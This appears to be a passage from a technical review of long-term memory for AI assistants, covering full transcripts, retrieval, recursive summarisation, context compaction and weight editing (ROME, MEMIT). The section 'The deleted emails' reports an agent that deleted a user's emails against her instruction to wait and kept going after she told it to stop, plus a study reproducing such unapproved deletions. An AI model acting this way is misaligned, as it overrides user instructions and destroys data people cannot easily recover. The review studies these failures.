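An earlier experiment by the same group supports this. In *Reproducing LightMem*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the same model only the user's side of each history, uncut, at about 19,000 tokens. It got 60.8% right, not far below the 67.3% it got with ten retrieved messages. That test used a different judge and left out the 56 questions about the assistant's own replies. But even if the model got all 56 wrong in the later study, its score there on the other 444 would rise only to 25%. The main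 difference between the tests was that the later one included the assistant's replies, some 77,000 tokens that seldom contained the answer, so the model most likely overlooked the evidence.

Truncation may matter more on BEAM. Tavakoli and colleagues give the length of their shortest conversations as 100,000 tokens in one place and 128,000 in another. If 128,000 is right, the limit removed more than a fifth of the text.

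Retrieval also misses relevant text. Zhou and colleagues also gave the model exactly the messages that BEAM's annotations mark as relevant, and it scored 77.7, about 20 points more than with any real search. On LongMemEval-S, a better search model raised the score from 63.2 to 78.0 for messages from either side. Researchers who propose new memory systems often don't compare them with plain retrieval. *Memory Tax* (2026) reviewed a group of influential memory papers and found only three that reported results for plain retrieval, not counting those whose systems were built on it.

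### Where the full transcript won

*EngramaBench* (Acuña, 2026) found the opposite. The benchmark has 150 questions about five invented people, each with 20 conversations. It compares the full transcript with two memory systems: Engrama, which stores people, events and their connections as a graph, and Mem0, a widely used system that extracts facts and retrieves the best matches. GPT-4o scored 61.9 out of 100 with the full transcript, 53.7 with Engrama and 48.1 with Mem0. Engrama is Acuña's own system, so the comparison is unlikely to have been designed to favour the transcript. Engrama did score higher than the transcript on questions that connect different areas of a person's life, 65.3 against 62.9, but there were only 30 such questions, so the difference is less than one answer.

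These results conflict with Zhou and colleagues' less than they seem to. *EngramaBench* doesn't test retrieval from raw messages, and Mem0 also trailed raw-message retrieval in Zhou and colleagues' test. The histories in *EngramaBench* were short too, judging by the cost. Answering the 150 questions with the full transcript cost $3.33, which pays for about 9,000 tokens a question at OpenAI's list price for that version of GPT-4o ($2.50 per million input tokens), or up to twice as many if a discount for repeated text applied.

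The evidence in *BioMem* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is harder to dismiss, because the study included plain retrieval and tested the same Qwen3 model. On medical conversations from the RealMem benchmark, the model scored 88.9 with the full transcript and 69.7 with retrieval when questions concerned facts that had changed. On questions that drew on several sessions, it scored 81.6 with the full transcript and 72.8 with retrieval. Retrieval did better only in a category called proactive alignment, where it scored 78.0 and the full transcript scored 74.0.

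### Length, model and type of question

Length probably explains most of the disagreement. The longest histories in a length test by Li and colleagues had a median of 48,000 tokens, half of what the Qwen3 model had to read when it scored 22.2. Fan and colleagues' *Hamlet* history was in the same range, so their result for full text fits this pattern. An ideal experiment would ask the same model the same questions with 20,000, 50,000 and 100,000 tokens of untruncated text. The two tests by Zhou and colleagues come closest, but they changed the kind of text as well as its length.

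The results on LongMemEval-S show that the strength of the model matters about as much. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) also tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash with full histories and with several memory systems.

| Model with full history | Score | Score of the alternative | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22.2 | 65.6 (ten retrieved user messages) | Zhou and colleagues |
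| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.4 | 71.0 (relevant conversations only) | Wu and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48.2 | 49.0 (Mem0, answers by GPT-5-mini) | Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit |
| GPT-4o | 60.6 | 87.0 (relevant conversations only) | Wu and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.6 | 65.6 (best memory system) | *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.4 | 49.0 (Mem0) | Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit |

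The judges and prompts differ, so gaps of a few points mean little, and GPT-5-mini judged its own answers. But scores for nearly the same text range from 22 to 82. The Qwen3 model's 22.2 is poor evidence about long transcripts in general, because Llama-3.1-8B, an older and smaller model, did better with a full history. But *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026) also reports low scores with full histories, between 19.2% and 38.0% for four open models.

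A developer with a strong model may still decide that the full transcript isn't worth the price. In *ZenBrain* (2026), the full history of about 106,000 tokens scored 52.2% on LongMemEval, while a retrieval memory scored 47.7% with fewer than 1,000 tokens per question.

The type of question also matters, but its effect depends on the length of the history. The full transcript was clearly better for questions about changed facts in Li and colleagues' medical conversations. In BEAM's million-token conversations, retrieval was better for these questions with all four models, by 17 to 31 points. The model can probably find both versions of Ana's address in a short history and see which came later, but in a very long history it may find only the old address.

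Scores on unanswerable questions were also lower with a longer transcript. GPT-4o handled 97.5% of these questions correctly with *EngramaBench*'s short transcripts, whereas Llama-4-Maverick scored only 20 at 100,000 tokens. These are different models, so length may not be the only reason.

Questions about time are difficult with any of these methods. GPT-4o scored 39.0 on them in *EngramaBench*, even though it had the whole transcript, which was short. Zhou and colleagues' model scored 61.2 on BEAM's questions about time when it was given exactly the messages marked as relevant, so better search alone would not have fixed the remaining errors.

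## A summary in place of the transcript

Replacing the full transcript with a summary makes the input much shorter, but if the summary leaves out Ana's peanut allergy, the model can't recover it from the input. In most of the experiments below, summaries preserved the gist of a history well but often lost dates, reversals and instructions about what not to do.

### Rewriting the memory

A conversation that goes on for months needs more than one summary. The usual solution is recursive. When the text reaches a set limit, a model combines the old summary and the new text into a new summary, and the system discards both sources. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively Summarizing Enables Long-Term Dialogue Memory in Large Language Models*, applied this at the end of every chat session. They started with an empty memory $M_0$ and computed

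$$M_i = \mathrm{LLM}(S_i,\, M_{i-1},\, P)$$

where $S_i$ is the text of session $i$, $M_{i-1}$ is the old memory and $P$ is the instruction, which limited the memory to 20 sentences. To write a reply, the model received only the latest memory and the current session.

Suppose Ana's third session puts "allergic to peanuts" into $M_3$, and her fourth is about a job interview. The model writes $M_4$ from only $M_3$ and the interview session. Unless Ana mentions the allergy again, it stays in the memory only if the model copies it into $M_4$ and every later version. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes the same limit in software agents, where the model no longer receives information in later steps of the session once a rewrite has discarded it.

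### Small losses, repeated

If every detail has a 95% chance of surviving each rewrite, the share left after ten rewrites is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

so a summariser that seems nearly faultless each time loses 40% of the details. This calculation assumes that the chance is the same for every detail and at every rewrite, whatever happened before.

Real losses are uneven. Suppose half the details are safe and each of the others has a 90% chance of surviving each rewrite. The first rewrite still loses 5% of all details on average. After ten rewrites, 67% of all details remain, compared with 60% if every detail had a 95% chance of surviving each rewrite, but only 35% of the vulnerable half are left. Ana's city is probably safe because she keeps mentioning places near her home, but her allergy may be among the vulnerable details.

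Two measurements differ from a constant rate of loss, one showing faster loss and the other slower. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) put 20 project decisions, such as a retry limit of seven instead of the usual three, into a long conversation and had a model summarise it repeatedly. The share that survived intact was 91% after one round, 62% after two and 46% after three. A constant 91% would have left 75% after three rounds. The summaries also became shorter each time relative to the original, which may explain the faster loss. Zahn and Chana propose a rival kind of memory, so they had an interest in summaries performing poorly.

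Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tracked whether three rules against cheating survived in coding agents' successive summaries. About 69% of the rules remained after the first summary and 36% after the tenth. If each summary had kept 69% of the rules in the previous one, under 3% would have remained after the tenth. Later summaries may lose fewer rules because a rule is easier to copy once the model has restated it. The average also combines very different models. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 of the three rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

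### Lost at writing or lost at retrieval

When a memory system gives a wrong answer, either it never stored the detail or its search missed it. *WhenLoss* (Yu, Lin and Wu, 2026) separated the two causes for seven memory systems on all 500 LongMemEval questions. The histories averaged 121,000 tokens across about 50 sessions, and each system could store only 5,000 tokens, about 4% of the history.

GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every question from several different inputs. One contained only the original messages with the evidence, another everything the system had stored, and another only what its search retrieved. Two subtractions then locate the loss:

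$$\text{writing loss} = \text{score(evidence)} - \text{score(whole memory)}$$

$$\text{retrieval loss} = \text{score(whole memory)} - \text{score(retrieved part)}$$

With only the evidence, the models got 53% right on average. The table shows the other scores, also averaged over the three models.

| System | What it stores | Whole memory | Retrieved part | Writing loss | Retrieval loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
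| Verbatim chunks | The most recent text, unchanged | 22 | 18 | 31 | 4 |
| Extractive summary | Messages picked by fixed rules | 26 | 22 | 27 | 4 |
| MemoryBank | Entries rated by importance and age | 30 | 25 | 23 | 5 |
| MemWalker | A tree of summaries | 35 | 27 | 18 | 8 |
| ReadAgent | A short gist of each session | 43 | 35 | 10 | 8 |
| Model-written summary | A summary of each session | 44 | 38 | 9 | 6 |
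| EPC | Evidence for likely future questions | 49 | 42 | 4 | 7 |

Six of the seven systems lost more at writing than at retrieval, though the difference was small for ReadAgent and the model-written summary. The researchers designed EPC (Expected Predictive Compression) themselves and rebuilt MemoryBank, MemWalker and ReadAgent from published descriptions, so the original versions of those three might do better.

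The scores are rough. An answer counted as right only if it contained the exact reference text, which is partly why the models failed on 47% of the questions even when given the evidence. Chance may also have raised some scores, because short answers such as numbers can match by luck. The models answered 22% of the questions correctly from the verbatim memory, though it held only the last 4% of each history.

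The study doesn't settle whether a summary is better than a full transcript of this length, because its "full context" condition, which scored 18%, included only the last 32,000 tokens. The study also summarised each session only once, so the information lost in writing the summaries comes from a single rewrite and doesn't compound as it does in the recursive method.

The loss depends heavily on how long the summary can be. When the model-written summary of the whole history was limited to 2,000 tokens, the models got 33% right. With 10,000 tokens they got 50%, and with 20,000 tokens 52%, almost as much as with the evidence alone. A 20,000-token summary is only a sixth as long as the transcript.

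### Summarising before the question is known

In *WhenLoss*, GPT-5.2 was told to preserve names, dates, numbers, preferences and negations in the summaries it wrote, but it often failed to. One user planned to move to Seattle around mid-March, and the summary mentioned relocation plans without the date. Another definitely preferred Thai food to Italian, but the summary mentioned only a discussion of food preferences. A third had dropped an advanced Python course, but the summary described the user as taking programming courses. When the researchers asked whether the user was still in the course, the answer was "Yes".

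At an average of 100 tokens per session, a summary has to leave out details. A model that writes the summary before seeing the question has little basis for keeping "mid-March" over any other detail, and naming the topic covers more of the session in fewer words. The resulting summary is readable but is a poor record of the session. The length limit can also make it impossible to follow the instruction to keep every date and number.

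Instead of giving the model a general instruction, EPC has it write five questions that someone might ask about the session, then look for the evidence that would answer each one. The system keeps the pieces that help answer the most questions and contain names, dates or numbers, and avoids repetition. Its memories contained 70% of the names, dates and numbers in the reference answers, compared with 55% for ordinary summaries. Its lead in accuracy was 10 points when one of the guessed questions resembled the real one and 4 points when none did.

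EPC calls the model twice per session, which could account for some of the gain, so the researchers gave the ordinary summariser a second pass to make its text more specific. This raised its score from 46% to 48% with GPT-5.2 answering, while EPC reached 51%. Guessing the questions seems to help more than a second call alone, although the advantage nearly vanished when the memory could hold 20,000 tokens.

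The loss can be worse for a relationship that changes, because one answer then needs several details. The model can explain how Laertes came to forgive Hamlet only if the memory contains his hatred, its cause and the reconciliation. If each detail has a 60% chance of surviving ten rewrites and the losses are independent, all three survive only 22% of the time. The instruction to update the memory may also lead the model to replace the old state with the new one, keeping "Laertes has forgiven Hamlet" but not the events that led to it.

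When Wang, Fu and colleagues checked the final memories of 100 dialogues by hand, 3.9% of the content lacked details, 3.2% had wrong relationships between people or events, and 2.7% was invented. One memory said that a user had given in to a cat, when she had actually given in to her daughters and got them a cat. These percentages cover only what the summaries contained, so they probably miss topics that the model left out entirely. Summaries don't always get relationships wrong, though. In the *Hamlet* experiment, Llama did almost as well on relationship questions with summaries as with the full text.

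### Training a model to rewrite its notes

A developer can also train the summariser. *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that reads a long document in pieces of 5,000 tokens. After each piece, it overwrites a memory of 1,024 tokens, and at the end it answers from the memory alone. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it leads to a reward. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and the algorithm reinforced all the memory rewrites in attempts that earned more reward than average, so nobody had to label which details were worth keeping.

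The table shows accuracy on questions that require facts from more than one passage. All three rows use Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, and the last row uses the trained version.

| Input to the model | 7,000 tokens | 112,000 | 896,000 | 3.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text, at most 120,000 tokens | 75.0 | 44.5 | 2.3 | not tested |
| Eight retrieved passages | 78.1 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 64.8 |
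| Trained rewriting (MemAgent) | 80.5 | 81.3 | 75.8 | 71.1 |

At 3.5 million tokens, the model rewrote its memory about 700 times, yet its accuracy was only 9 points lower than on the shortest text. Each rewrite must have kept the facts it needed more than 99.9% of the time. Without training, the same procedure still beat giving the model the full text, but its accuracy fell substantially as the text grew. Training therefore prevents much of the loss that builds up over repeated rewrites. The trained model's advantage over simple retrieval is less certain, because each test had only 128 questions and a margin of error of about 7 points.

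However, MemAgent has a large advantage over an assistant's summariser because the question is in its window the whole time, so it can discard everything that doesn't bear on it. Ana's assistant has to write its summary in June for a restaurant question that may come in December. To use MemAgent's method, it would have to keep the transcript and reread all of it for every new question.

Even when the model can see the question, it can keep irrelevant facts and lose the ones it needs. One question asked for the headquarters of the company where Sachin Warrier, an Indian singer, had worked as a software engineer. The model filled its memory with the headquarters of irrelevant companies, including a Canadian pizza chain. At step 289 it found that Tata Consultancy Services is based in Mumbai and added this at the end of the memory, where the length limit cut it off one step later. The model no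 longer had the location in memory when it read, at step 433, that Warrier had worked for Tata.

*MEM1* (2025) applies the idea to agents that search the web. At each step the model sees the question, its previous summary, its last search query and the results, and writes a new cumulative summary before searching again. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory*, group MEM1 with MemAgent and point out that both keep their memory entirely as text in the context. Better training makes the model less likely to leave a detail out of its summary, but neither method can recover a detail once it has been left out.

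### Compaction in coding agents

Coding agents read files, run commands and receive long outputs, so they can fill even a large window within one task. According to Salle and colleagues, most of the widely used agents, including Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Cursor, handle this with compaction. The Claude app does the same in long chats. Compaction usually starts when the window is 90–95% full. Anthropic's API can also delete old tool results without summarising them.

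*Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the instruction that OpenAI's Codex CLI uses. The model must write a handoff for another model, covering the progress so far, key decisions, constraints or user preferences, and the next steps. The next model is told that a different model began the task and that it should build on that work.

Agents differ in what they keep word for word. *RECAP* (2026), which trains agents with compaction, keeps the original task prompt and the latest step in the window beside the summary. Salle and colleagues kept only the system prompt and replaced everything else, including the user's task, with the summary, so the rules of the task remained only if the model had restated them in the summary.

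Their agents nevertheless kept working well. When compaction started at 160,000 tokens, the GPT models went through 15 to 28 compactions per run on average, but GPT-5.4 scored about the same as with one or two. Claude Opus 4.6 was similarly stable. The score of GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, for reproducing research papers fell from about 0.60 to 0.38. Performance was probably stable in general because an agent's code stays on disk, where the agent can read it again after compaction.

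If a summary omits a user's instruction to leave a certain file alone, the model can't recover that instruction from disk. Salle and colleagues checked whether summaries kept such instructions in 44 real coding sessions, using 269 requirements that users had stated before a compaction. The next summary omitted 6% of the requirements about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what not to touch. A benchmark that scores only the finished program would miss most of this damage.

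### The deleted emails

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, described having this problem herself, in posts that Willison (2026) reproduces. She had connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her Mac mini. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent started deleting emails anyway. She wrote "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW" from her phone, but it continued until she ran to the computer.

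Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the same workflow had run for weeks on a small test inbox. That fits her explanation, since a small inbox wouldn't fill the context window. But Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* also quotes her as saying that she had removed the "be proactive" instructions she could find, might have missed some, and hadn't worked that part out.

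The reports are all based on Yue's account and screenshots, but they disagree on the damage. Goldman writes that the agents deleted her entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that an agent attempted to delete emails. A lost instruction could explain why the deletions began, but not why they continued after she had told the agent to stop.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment based on the incident. The researchers gave an agent an inbox and a similar instruction to wait. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In 100 sessions, it never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions when sent a message such as "continue". The instruction was missing from the summary in 28 of those 30.

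Compaction may not have caused all the deletions, because the researchers didn't send the same "continue" message to an agent with its full history. Repeating the instruction after compaction lowered the number of sessions with deletions to 13. In one example, the summary had changed the task along with the rule, replacing a request for suggestions with the task of deleting promotional mail and spam.

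In a broader test, the summarisers and other compression methods kept only 17% of such instructions on average. Most cases placed the instruction at the start of about 100,000 tokens of text, sometimes stitched together from unrelated chats, so 17% is probably too low for a normal session. In Salle and colleagues' real coding sessions, 81% of requirements survived the next compaction.

In one simple remedy, a small model read each user message and copied any standing instructions into a separate list, which the system attached to the summary. The list kept 90–95% of the instructions, and the answering model followed them in 93–96% of cases, up from about 54%, which is close to chance because each case offered two choices. Ana's allergy would similarly go in a separate entry that no rewrite of the summary could remove.

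### When a summary is good enough

A summary can be better than the text it replaces. *WhenLoss* includes a second benchmark, LoCoMo, whose conversations average only 9,000 tokens, so the models could read each one in full. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 got 46% right from the full text, 51% from a 2,000-token summary and 61% from the evidence alone. The summary lost some evidence but apparently removed enough irrelevant text to make up for the loss.

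Wang and colleagues found a similar result in their 2023 dialogue experiments. Human raters scored GPT-3.5's replies from 0 to 2 for consistency with earlier sessions, and the average was 1.45 with the recursive summary and 1.32 with the full history. But those histories were under 4,000 tokens, and a consistent reply needs less detail than an answer to "When is the user moving?". In LifeState-Bench, GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-R1 also did about as well with summaries as with the full text, again on histories that fitted easily in the context window.

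A summary of 5,000 tokens is about 4% as long as a LongMemEval history, so the reduction in length is larger than these differences in accuracy. That is a good tradeoff for an assistant that mostly needs to know Ana's tastes, work and plans.

A developer who also needs the user's exact words can combine the summary with retrieval. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-3.5 with five retrieved messages scored 76.9 out of 100 for consistency, with GPT-4 as the judge. Adding the recursive summary raised the score to 90.7.

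## Editing a single fact in the weights

Knowledge editing changes the model's weights, so Ana's history doesn't have to go back into the context window before every question. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced its successor, MEMIT, which can write thousands of facts at once. Both methods scored close to 100% on the tests of the time. They did much worse on later tests, especially when the model had to write a whole answer or draw a conclusion from the new fact.

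### The feed-forward layer as a memory

Each layer of a language model has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes every token separately. ROME and MEMIT write to the feed-forward network, which computes

$$k = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x), \qquad m = Wk$$

for each token. Here $x$ is the list of numbers that represents the token at that point, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W$ are weight matrices, and $\sigma$ is a fixed function that pushes negative numbers towards zero. The layer adds $m$ to the token's representation and passes the result on.

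Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a memory that returns the value $m$ when it receives the key $k$. These keys and values are separate from those in attention. When the model reads "Ana", $W_{\text{in}}$ produces a key that represents her, and $W$ turns the key into whatever this layer has stored about her. One matrix can hold many pairs of keys and values. Each key would return exactly its own value if all the keys were at right angles to one another, but real keys overlap, so changing the value for one key also changes what other keys return.

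### Choosing a layer by causal tracing

To find out which layers recall a fact, the researchers ran GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, in three ways on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". First they ran it normally and saved all its internal states. Then they added random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely. Finally, they kept the noise but restored one saved state, at one layer and one token. If "Seattle" became likely again, that state carried information about the answer.

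Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring the output of feed-forward networks recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the output of attention recovered only 1.6. ROME therefore edits one feed-forward layer in the middle of the model and takes its key from the last token of the subject. Based on similar tracing in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, Meng and colleagues had MEMIT edit layers 3 to 8 together.

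### Finding the key and the value

An edit starts from a subject $s$, a relation $r$ and a target $o_*$, such as "Ana", "lives in" and "Porto". ROME runs the model on 50 short random texts, each followed by "Ana", and averages the keys at her name to get $k_*$. Averaging makes the edit depend less on the text before the name.

Nobody knows in advance which value will make the model answer "Porto", so ROME searches for one. It replaces the layer's output at "Ana" with a vector $z$ and adjusts $z$ step by step, with all weights frozen, to minimise

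$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o_* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

In this formula, $p$ is the prompt "Ana lives in", $x_j$ is one of $N$ random texts placed before it, $P_z$ gives the model's predictions with $z$ in place, and $P$ gives its original predictions. The first term is small when "Porto" is likely after the prompt. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two sets of predictions differ, and $p'$ is "Ana is a", so the second term penalizes a $z$ that changes the model's predictions about what Ana is, for example by making "city" likely. The best $z$ becomes the new value $v_*$.

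The key at "Ana" contains no information about the relation, because the model processes text from left to right and hasn't reached "lives in" yet. "Ana lives in" and "Ana is allergic to" therefore have the same key, so $v_*$ must contain whatever makes the edit change her home and not her allergy.

### Writing the value by least squares

The new matrix $\hat W$ should return $v_*$ for $k_*$ and otherwise behave like $W$. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys the layer already uses and the columns of $V$ their values. ROME solves

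$$\min_{\hat W}\ \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

where the double bars stand for the sum of squared errors. The method assumes that training made $W$ the best fit to the old pairs, so $WKK^\top = VK^\top$. Write $C = KK^\top$, which records how often the layer uses each direction. Setting the derivative to zero, with a vector $\Lambda$ of multipliers for the constraint, gives

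$$\hat W C - VK^\top = \Lambda k_*^\top \quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$$

Multiplying by $k_*$ and requiring the result to equal $v_*$ fixes the multipliers:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The change to $W$ is a rank-one matrix, meaning a column of numbers times a row of numbers. The original keys from training are unknown, so ROME estimates $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text. The overall scale of the estimate doesn't matter because it cancels out.

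MEMIT drops the strict constraint and counts errors on the new facts together with errors on the old ones, which *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies as the major difference between the two methods' objectives. If the columns of $K_1$ and $M_1$ are the new keys and values, the change is

$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1 - WK_1$$

where $R$ is what the old weights get wrong about the new facts. $C_0$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over sample text, multiplied by a number $\lambda$ that says how strongly to protect old knowledge, typically 15,000. MEMIT also divides the work among layers. In GPT-J, layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what is still missing, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest.

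### An example in two dimensions

Suppose keys consist of two numbers and have length one, and $C$ is the identity matrix, meaning that the layer uses all directions equally. Ana's key is $k_* = (1,0)$, and $d = v_* - Wk_*$ is the change that makes the model answer "Porto". The formula for ROME then reduces to

$$\hat W = W + d\,k_*^\top$$

and a question with key $q$ gets its old output plus $(k_* \cdot q)\,d$.

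| Question | Key | Added to the output |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt used for the edit | (1, 0) | $d$ |
| A rephrased question about Ana's home | (0.8, 0.6) | $0.8d$ |
| A different fact | (0.6, 0.8) | $0.6d$ |

The rephrased question might be "In which city does Ana live?", where the words before her name change the key. The different fact might be about Anna, another user, who lives in Madrid. For the rephrased question, the edit pushes the model towards "Porto" at 80% of full strength, which is probably enough to produce that answer. For a question about Anna, the push should be zero but is 60%. If that outweighs the model's existing association between Anna and Madrid, the model will answer "Porto" for her too.

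Weakening the edit doesn't solve the problem. If $C_0$ were the identity matrix, MEMIT would write only half of $d$, and the three questions would get $0.5d$, $0.4d$ and $0.3d$. The edit would affect the question about Anna less, but its effect on the rephrased question would shrink by the same proportion.

The matrix $C$ can protect Anna more selectively. If $C$ counts her key once in addition to the identity matrix, ROME adds only $0.37d$ to her output, but the amount added for the rephrased question drops to $0.62d$. If $C$ protects her completely, ROME adds nothing to her output and $0.35d$ for the rephrased question. The rephrased question's key lies between Ana's original key and Anna's, so protecting Anna also weakens the edit for the rephrased question. This is the conflict between generalisation (the edit works on rephrasings) and specificity (it leaves other facts alone). Real keys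 have thousands of numbers, so many more directions can separate Ana from Anna, but their keys can still overlap.

### The scores from 2022

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements that they wrote so that the model couldn't have learned them in training. An edit counted as effective if it made the false answer more probable than the true one, and as general if it did so on rephrased prompts. It counted as specific if the true answer remained more probable for similar subjects.

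| Model and method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, one layer fine-tuned | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, the same with a limit on the change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Unlimited fine-tuning carried over to rephrasings but changed the answers for many similar subjects. Limited fine-tuning changed fewer of those answers but carried over less well to rephrasings. ROME nearly avoided this tradeoff. After ROME changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL described him as the inventor of the first vaccine but still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as it had before the edit.

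These scores only measure whether the new target is more probable than the old answer. A target with a probability of 2% counts as a success if the old answer has 1%, even if the model would say something else. In GPT-2 XL, the new target led the old answer by 97.9 percentage points on the original prompt but by 62.7 on rephrasings, so the edit was weaker on rephrasings than the score of 96.4 suggests.

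In MEMIT's main result, Meng and colleagues wrote 10,000 true facts into GPT-J at once. The model then correctly answered 96.7% of the original prompts and 89.7% of the rephrased ones. Its accuracy on unrelated questions was 26.6%, compared with 27.0% before the edits.

### Facts that should follow from the edit

If Ana lives in Porto, she lives in Portugal, and a restaurant near her home is in Porto. Cohen, Biran and colleagues call such consequences ripple effects and built a benchmark of 5,000 edits to test them in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then also name Prince as Carminowe's sibling, and it should name Carminowe when a question about Prince's siblings uses Prince's full name or calls him the founder of Paisley Park Records. Other questions check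 that the edit leaves other facts unchanged, such as the name of Prince's mother and that Tyka Nelson is his sister.

In tests of three editing methods on five models, the edits usually changed the fact itself but often failed to update other facts that depend on it. Larger models did better, and edits to well-known subjects caused more logical errors. Placing the new fact in the context, without changing the weights, scored best but still produced many mistakes. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that models did worst on two-step questions, and that scores on a related benchmark fell as the number of steps rose.

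This weakness is unsurprising given how ROME computes $v_*$. The search only requires that "Porto" be likely after one prompt, not that the new value give later layers what they need to look up Porto's restaurants or the river that runs through it. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports a similar weakness when Llama 3.1 had to compare, count or sort edited facts. In one setting, the model averaged 27.5% with ROME and 26.1% with MEMIT. It reached 43.2% with AlphaEdit, a later method that restricts each change to directions that should disturb little existing knowledge.

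Reversed questions fail for the simpler reason that the edit wrote its value at the key for Ana, while "Who lives in Porto?" produces the key for Porto. Meng and colleagues write that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. A developer could add a second edit that answers "Who lives in Porto?" with "Ana", but the model might then name her whenever anyone asks about the city's residents. The fine-tuned model in Lampinen and colleagues' experiment also had difficulty with reversals, so the problem isn't limited to editing.

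### When the model has to write the answer itself

Most early tests used teacher forcing, in which the test program gives the model the correct answer one token at a time and checks whether the model would have predicted each next token. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model gets "Wilhelm" wrong, it still receives "Wilhelm" before it has to predict "Conrad". The program also stops at the length of the correct answer, so it doesn't check what the model would have written next.

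In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested edits on questions that a model had answered wrongly. For each question, they edited the right answer into the original model and asked the question again. The edited model wrote its answer freely, and another model judged whether it was correct. Llama-2-7b-chat answered an average of 38.5% correctly across six editing methods, whereas earlier tests had given averages of about 96%. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8b, in percent.

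| Method | Original question, old test | Original question, free answer | Rephrased, old test | Rephrased, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME (corrected version) | 98.7 | 69.1 | 86.5 | 57.0 |
| MEMIT | 96.7 | 64.9 | 88.6 | 56.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 56.0 | 98.8 | 57.6 |
| WISE | 91.0 | 12.1 | 87.6 | 13.8 |
| GRACE | 99.9 | 1.8 | 36.6 | 10.3 |

Much of the drop came from text after the answer. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote Röntgen's full name repeatedly. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, an edited model followed the target "April 1st" with "ends at noon on April 2nd". In a smaller test on 3,000 questions, the judge accepted 78.3% of the answers after a ROME edit when the researchers cut them to the right length, but only 55.6% when the model's output ran until it stopped on its own. The lower figure probably understates how often the edit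 stored the fact, but it is the fairer measure for an assistant because nobody will cut Ana's answers to the right length.

Adding ordinary task instructions to the question lowered GRACE's score in the old test from 99.8% to 41.2%. In Fan and colleagues' *Hamlet* experiment, each question came with a scene from the play, and the added text may also have kept Llama from using the stored corrections.

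### Single edits in 2026

Ren, Song and colleagues repeated the test in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. They made one edit at a time and let the model answer freely. SCR, the last method in the table, retrieves the new fact as text and leaves the weights unchanged.

| Method | Original prompt | Rephrased | Unrelated questions | Consequences |
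|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 36.0 | 42.0 | 3.0 | 18.0 |
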